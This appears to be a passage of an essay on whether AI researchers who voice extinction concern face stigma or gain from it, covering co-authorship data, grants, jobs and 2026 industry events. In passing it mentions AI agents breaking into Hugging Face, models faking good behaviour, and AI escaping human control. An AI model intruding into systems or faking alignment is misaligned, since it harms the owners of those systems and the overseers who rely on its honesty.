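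Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence arises because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, and it has little to do with a quarrel between the fields.

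Differences in method may explain some of the distance between safety and ethics researchers. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only 11 percent mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Someone who runs automated tests on a model may have no paper to write with someone who interviews people whose benefits were cut off by an algorithm, even if they get on very well.

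The labels are also uncertain. Silva defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put research on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category. Only 27.3 percent of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research met this definition. Many of the people they call safety researchers may therefore study noisy data or unexplained predictions and have no connection with the dispute over extinction.

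Some of the separation from academia is safety researchers' own choice. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote in 2023 that he had asked those outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger also wrote that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to think its members were very confident and knew very little. Avoiding a co-author because of their own careless claims is an ordinary judgement, but avoiding everyone who has ever posted on LessWrong would be stigma by association.

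Roytburg and Miller write of a high "social and professional cost" of working across the divide, but co-authorship records can't show whether anyone suffered it. A better test would compare, over time, people who signed the 2023 statement with similar researchers who didn't. If signatories went from ten new co-authors a year to eleven, while the others went from ten to fourteen, signing might have reduced signatories' new co-authors by about three a year. The comparison would also have to exclude signatories who changed subject or left for a non-profit around the time they signed.

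### An experiment with CVs

An experiment with invented candidates, like the one on former mental patients, could avoid most of these problems. Academics who have served on hiring committees would each see one realistic CV, with or without a signature on a statement about extinction, and say whether they would shortlist the candidate.

If academics would shortlist 30 percent of the candidates without the signature and 20 percent of those with it, the study would need about 290 ratings in each group, each from a different person, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Getting 580 people would take roughly 14,500 emails at the UAP survey's response rate of about 4 percent, or around 4,000 at AI Impacts' rate of about one in seven. Like Gates's emails, the invitation should not mention extinction.

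A third group should see a CV that lists a signature on a privacy statement, because few people list open letters on a CV and a committee might dislike seeing one on any subject. The researchers could also vary the job, to test whether academics penalize the candidate even where views on extinction are irrelevant.

A study of CVs would still miss several of the places where harm is most likely, such as the supervisor's confidential letter, the conversation over dinner on the day of the interview, and a colleague's memory of an argument on Twitter. It would also leave out students who gave up before applying for jobs. Academics who know that no real post is at stake may judge candidates more fairly, or more carelessly, than they would when choosing a colleague for life. And a signature associates the candidate with Hinton and Bengio, so it may make a better impression than a blog post that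 predicts the end of the world.

The study could also miss a small penalty. Detecting a fall from 30 percent to 27 percent would take about 3,550 ratings in each group. Yet small penalties can add up over a career. If extinction concern reduced a researcher's chances by 5 percent at each of five stages, from finding a supervisor to getting tenure, it would reduce the chance of passing all five by about 23 percent.

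## Rewards for voicing the concern, and costs of doubting it

A researcher who loses a job offer because they worry about human extinction may still gain overall if the same worry helps them get a grant or a better-paid job elsewhere. AI safety now has a lot of funding, but most of it pays for research that people can do without believing that AI threatens human survival, and those who do believe it rarely have to say so in public to get a grant.

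### Grants, fellowships and computing time

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest private funders of AI safety. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research. It offered start-up money to new professors and to people seeking faculty jobs. A department might overlook opinions it finds embarrassing if a candidate brings a grant for a new laboratory.

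Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask how their proposals related to its own motivations, such as the possibility that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with their users' goals. But it called this possibility speculative, and it encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the subject. It also set a higher bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI than for most experiments. A researcher who wanted to argue that AI could kill everyone would therefore have had a harder time getting funded than one who wanted to test whether a model fakes good behaviour.

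Applicants for AI governance grants had to accept more of the premise. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, was for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The organisation also funds work that doesn't depend on concern about extinction. Its *Funding Opportunity* (2026) offered between $10 million and $30 million for projects on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries.

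The British government has become a large funder too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in their first round. The UK government announced in February 2026 that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million of this. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud-computing business also back the project. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported over 800 applications for the first 60 grants, a success rate of about 7.5 percent. The money may not be dependable, because in February the government promised a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

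Some grants are less directly about extinction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards, chosen from over 300 applications, for protecting systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from the risks of AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited technical work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced models. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* also offers researchers outside industry free computing time on a shared set of 80 specialised chips for machine-learning safety research.

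The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowship comes closest to paying people for the concern itself. It funds doctoral students of "AI existential safety", who can hardly apply without discussing how AI might cause a catastrophe.

| Programme | Size of award | Does the applicant need extinction concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | No, though the work may have to address AI with conflicting goals |
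| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | No |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK AI Security Institute | Up to £200,000 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million | No |
| Buterin doctoral fellowship | About $40,000 a year, plus fees | Not formally, but the research must aim to prevent an existential catastrophe |

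### Jobs and attention

Employers in AI safety mostly select for skill and experience. The short list of criteria in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a grant-making fellowship, includes good judgement, clear communication, relevant papers, and time spent in earlier mentorship programmes or safety organisations, but no opinion about extinction. But people usually get such experience among colleagues who worry about extinction, so an outsider would be at a disadvantage even if nobody asked what they believed.

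At AI companies, the biggest reward is probably shares. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The listing must have made some employees rich, including both people who joined because they feared extinction and people who joined because they liked writing software.

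The Center for AI Safety also claims that this money keeps researchers from criticising Anthropic, for fear of losing grants or jobs. It describes the company's leaders as "roughly" the only funders of the AI safety world, which is hard to reconcile with the many governments, companies and charities behind the Alignment Project. The center had also just organised a public statement against Anthropic, so it isn't neutral. Still, more than 1,000 people signed that statement, and researchers who depend on Anthropic's money would have had an obvious reason not to.

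Attention is the reward that depends most on saying publicly that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon was little known before he resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it had more than 170 million views within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Coxon had to give up his job to get that attention. An academic could give the same warning without resigning, but would probably attract far less interest, because the public wanted to know what people inside the companies believed.

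### The argument that alarm pays

Several critics argue that talk of extinction makes money for AI companies and distorts research. Supporters of this argument don't all accept the same premises.

**Warnings make AI look powerful.** In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender agreed that apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, calling them a fantasy that makes people think companies have a super-technology they should buy as soon as possible. Warning of catastrophe is a strange way to advertise, though. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

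The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if companies wanted to spread the idea of extinction, they would hardly discourage their staff from discussing it. He notes that when the research group Palisade published interviews with AI company employees about existential risk, most of the speakers had already left their companies. His reply shows that companies want to control what employees say, but they might want that even if they found a chief executive's carefully worded warnings useful.

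Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote a post backing Coxon and putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios reports that people widely read the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before the company's IPO.

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that whenever doomers "scream that AI is going to kill us all", venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Anthropic's flotation came about ten weeks after Hubinger's estimate, so the estimate evidently didn't frighten investors away. But investors could also look at the company's products and sales, and nobody knows how much it would have raised if its staff had never mentioned extinction. Gebru's version of the argument partly reverses the order of events. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina* summarizes her view that the rush to go public drives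 companies to neglect ethics and promote stories of superintelligence.

**Warnings help companies escape regulation.** In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that the heads of AI companies present their products as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. People worried about extinction can agree with her about the lobbying. In its statement against Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety also accused the company of seeking "self-serving regulation."

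But warnings can create legal and political trouble for the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used them to argue for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to advanced AI development. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and quoted leading figures from all five on the dangers of their products.

**The money draws research away from present harms.** Marcus guesses, without giving a source, that doomers have received close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and complains that none of the safety work they sponsored has solved the core problem. A billion dollars would be about an eightieth of what Anthropic raised when it went public, but universities work with much smaller sums, and a few million can determine what a laboratory studies for years. For example, demand from students and funders drew language researchers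 into interpretability. It is harder to say whether this took anyone away from studying discrimination or surveillance, because those researchers might otherwise have worked on translation.

Grants might also change what researchers say. When a funder asks how her work relates to superintelligence, an applicant who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is nonsense has a reason to sound more worried than she is. This would be preference falsification in the opposite direction from the kind doomers complain about. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

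None of this requires doomers to be insincere, and Marcus doesn't think they are. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that the present situation came mostly from good intentions. He complains that doomers wanted to slow AI down, but gave AI companies free publicity and drowned out calmer predictions. A professor who accepts this may think doomers have been foolish, but has no reason to call them dishonest.

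The argument also applies much better to companies than to academics. A doctoral student who brings up the risk of extinction in a seminar makes no money when an AI company goes public, and most of the grants she might win would be open to her even if she had said nothing.

### What doubters say it costs them

In September 2026 Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect quoted her in an article arguing that journalists trust people in the industry because those people build the technology. The article described an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton called a more than 10 percent chance of extinction "not unreasonable" and the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god."

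Anyone can watch that interview, so it is better evidence than a researcher's memory of a remark at a conference. But one interview can't show how journalists usually treat the two sides, just as Krueger's memories of being mocked can't show how departments usually treat doomers. Sceptics did get coverage that autumn. Besides the Spanish interview with Bender, the journalist Gil Duran gave Gebru a whole podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). Gebru had also just won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", for work that included investigating AI hype. Someone could test Bender's complaint by counting how often news programmes invited each side and how many challenging questions they asked each. Even if she is right about journalists, it wouldn't follow that sceptics have papers rejected or lose academic jobs.

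The best-documented case of a critic losing a job is that of Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. Time reports that she refused a demand to remove her name from a paper about biases in large language models, and that she says Google fired her while Google says she resigned. According to Wired, her superior Jeff Dean called the paper subpar and said its authors hadn't followed the approval process, while Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship.

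This is stronger evidence than most doomers have, because the date, the paper and the employer's reply are all public. However, Gebru lost her job after a dispute over a paper that criticised a technology Google was developing, not for doubting extinction. An employee who wanted to publish a paper saying the same models might kill everyone could easily have met the same response. Academics seem to have treated her well. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she took part in several NeurIPS workshops the following week and found the community's support "therapeutic".

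Gebru also told the journalist Julia Angwin that researchers who uncover the harms of AI are "extremely under-resourced". She may well be right, but most of the people who applied to the Alignment Project are under-resourced too. Showing that funders penalise doubt about extinction risk would require comparing equally good proposals from believers and doubters, and no such comparison seems to exist.

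Prejudice makes these accounts still harder to interpret. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Gebru recalled seeing only four or five Black people at academic AI conferences. If the field ignores a Black woman who doubts that AI will cause extinction, the reason may be her race, her sex, or her use of methods from outside computer science, rather than her doubts. Similarly, colleagues who reject a doomer's work may be objecting to weak experiments rather than to the doomer's views.

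### The AI companies from July to November 2026

People inside AI companies expressed worry about AI much more often in the second half of 2026. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that more than 1,000 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a late July petition for a way to slow development. Information Age puts the total at over 1,250. The signatories included Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, although Meta AI's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

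The petition asked for the means to slow down if necessary. People could sign it because they feared cyberattacks or social disruption, so the number of signatures isn't the number of doomers. Signing with a thousand colleagues is also much safer than speaking alone.

Coxon spoke out alone on 8 September, writing that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity by 2030. Common Dreams reports that several researchers supported him under their own names. Besides Hubinger, they included Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and said his day job had been to think about how to prevent this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had also left DeepMind, was more worried about the companies' power than about extinction.

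Mowshowitz calls these events a "preference cascade", the kind of chain reaction Kuran described. His article opens with Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast and his team's chips would speed it up. Coxon's account also fits, since he said senior people choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. But Hubinger and Turner are poor examples, because both had jobs that involved preventing AI from escaping human control, so their colleagues can't have been very surprised. To identify people who had been hiding their views, one would need to know what they thought before September.

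Events probably mattered as well as courage. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Coxon thought people took his warning seriously because they had seen such attacks. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. After that, an engineer who repeated the warning was agreeing with some of the most powerful people in the industry.

Besides giving up his job, Coxon faced personal attacks for speaking. Marcus listed lies and insults about him, in which strangers attacked his honesty and his record. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a "Hoax". Two months later, some critics were just as scornful of the wider movement. The description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticizes Democrats' ties to "'AI safety' grifters".

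To call someone a grifter is to accuse them of being in it for the money. When people told Krueger he was crazy in 2013, hardly anyone could have accused him of getting rich by voicing his fears. Doomers have become easier to accuse of greed as grants, shares and fame have grown. A student who worries about extinction may therefore hear fewer jokes about the *Terminator* films and more questions about who pays her.

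### Signs of change in universities

The clearest academic reaction came from mathematicians. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed an open letter to its president on 16 September expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Fellows of the Society are about as secure as scientists can be, and a mathematician doesn't need approval from machine-learning reviewers. The letter shows that respected academics could voice alarm, but it doesn't show that a doctoral student in computer vision could do the same.

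Well-known AI professors mostly repeated what they had already said. For example, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes new statements from Hinton and Bengio. Statements from professors who had previously kept quiet or mocked the idea would be more informative.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. If that is typical of the field, many researchers would agree with a student who wants a slowdown, though a researcher can favour one without believing that AI threatens human survival.

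A Harvard course offers some evidence that the subject had become respectable before Coxon resigned. *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), a computer science course that also ran in autumn 2025, includes sessions on AI that improves itself, a question-and-answer session with Altman, and a visit from Ajeya Cotra, who has written about how AI might take over. Applicants had to submit an assignment by 5 August and could still be turned away. Students on the course can discuss loss of control as ordinary coursework. But Harvard planned it before September, so it isn't evidence that Coxon's resignation changed anything.

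Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) describes a law school course on the values, incentives and anxieties behind AI. Although "alarmist" is an unflattering word, the headline lists it as one of three positions a student might hold.

Enrolment figures would be a poor measure of any change in stigma. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026), enrolment in computer and information sciences at American four-year institutions fell by more than 8 percent between spring 2025 and spring 2026, as job postings for software developers declined. Meanwhile, students of psychology, music and other subjects were filling AI classes because they expected employers to ask about AI. A course on AI safety could therefore grow because students are worried about extinction or because they want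 AI on their CVs.
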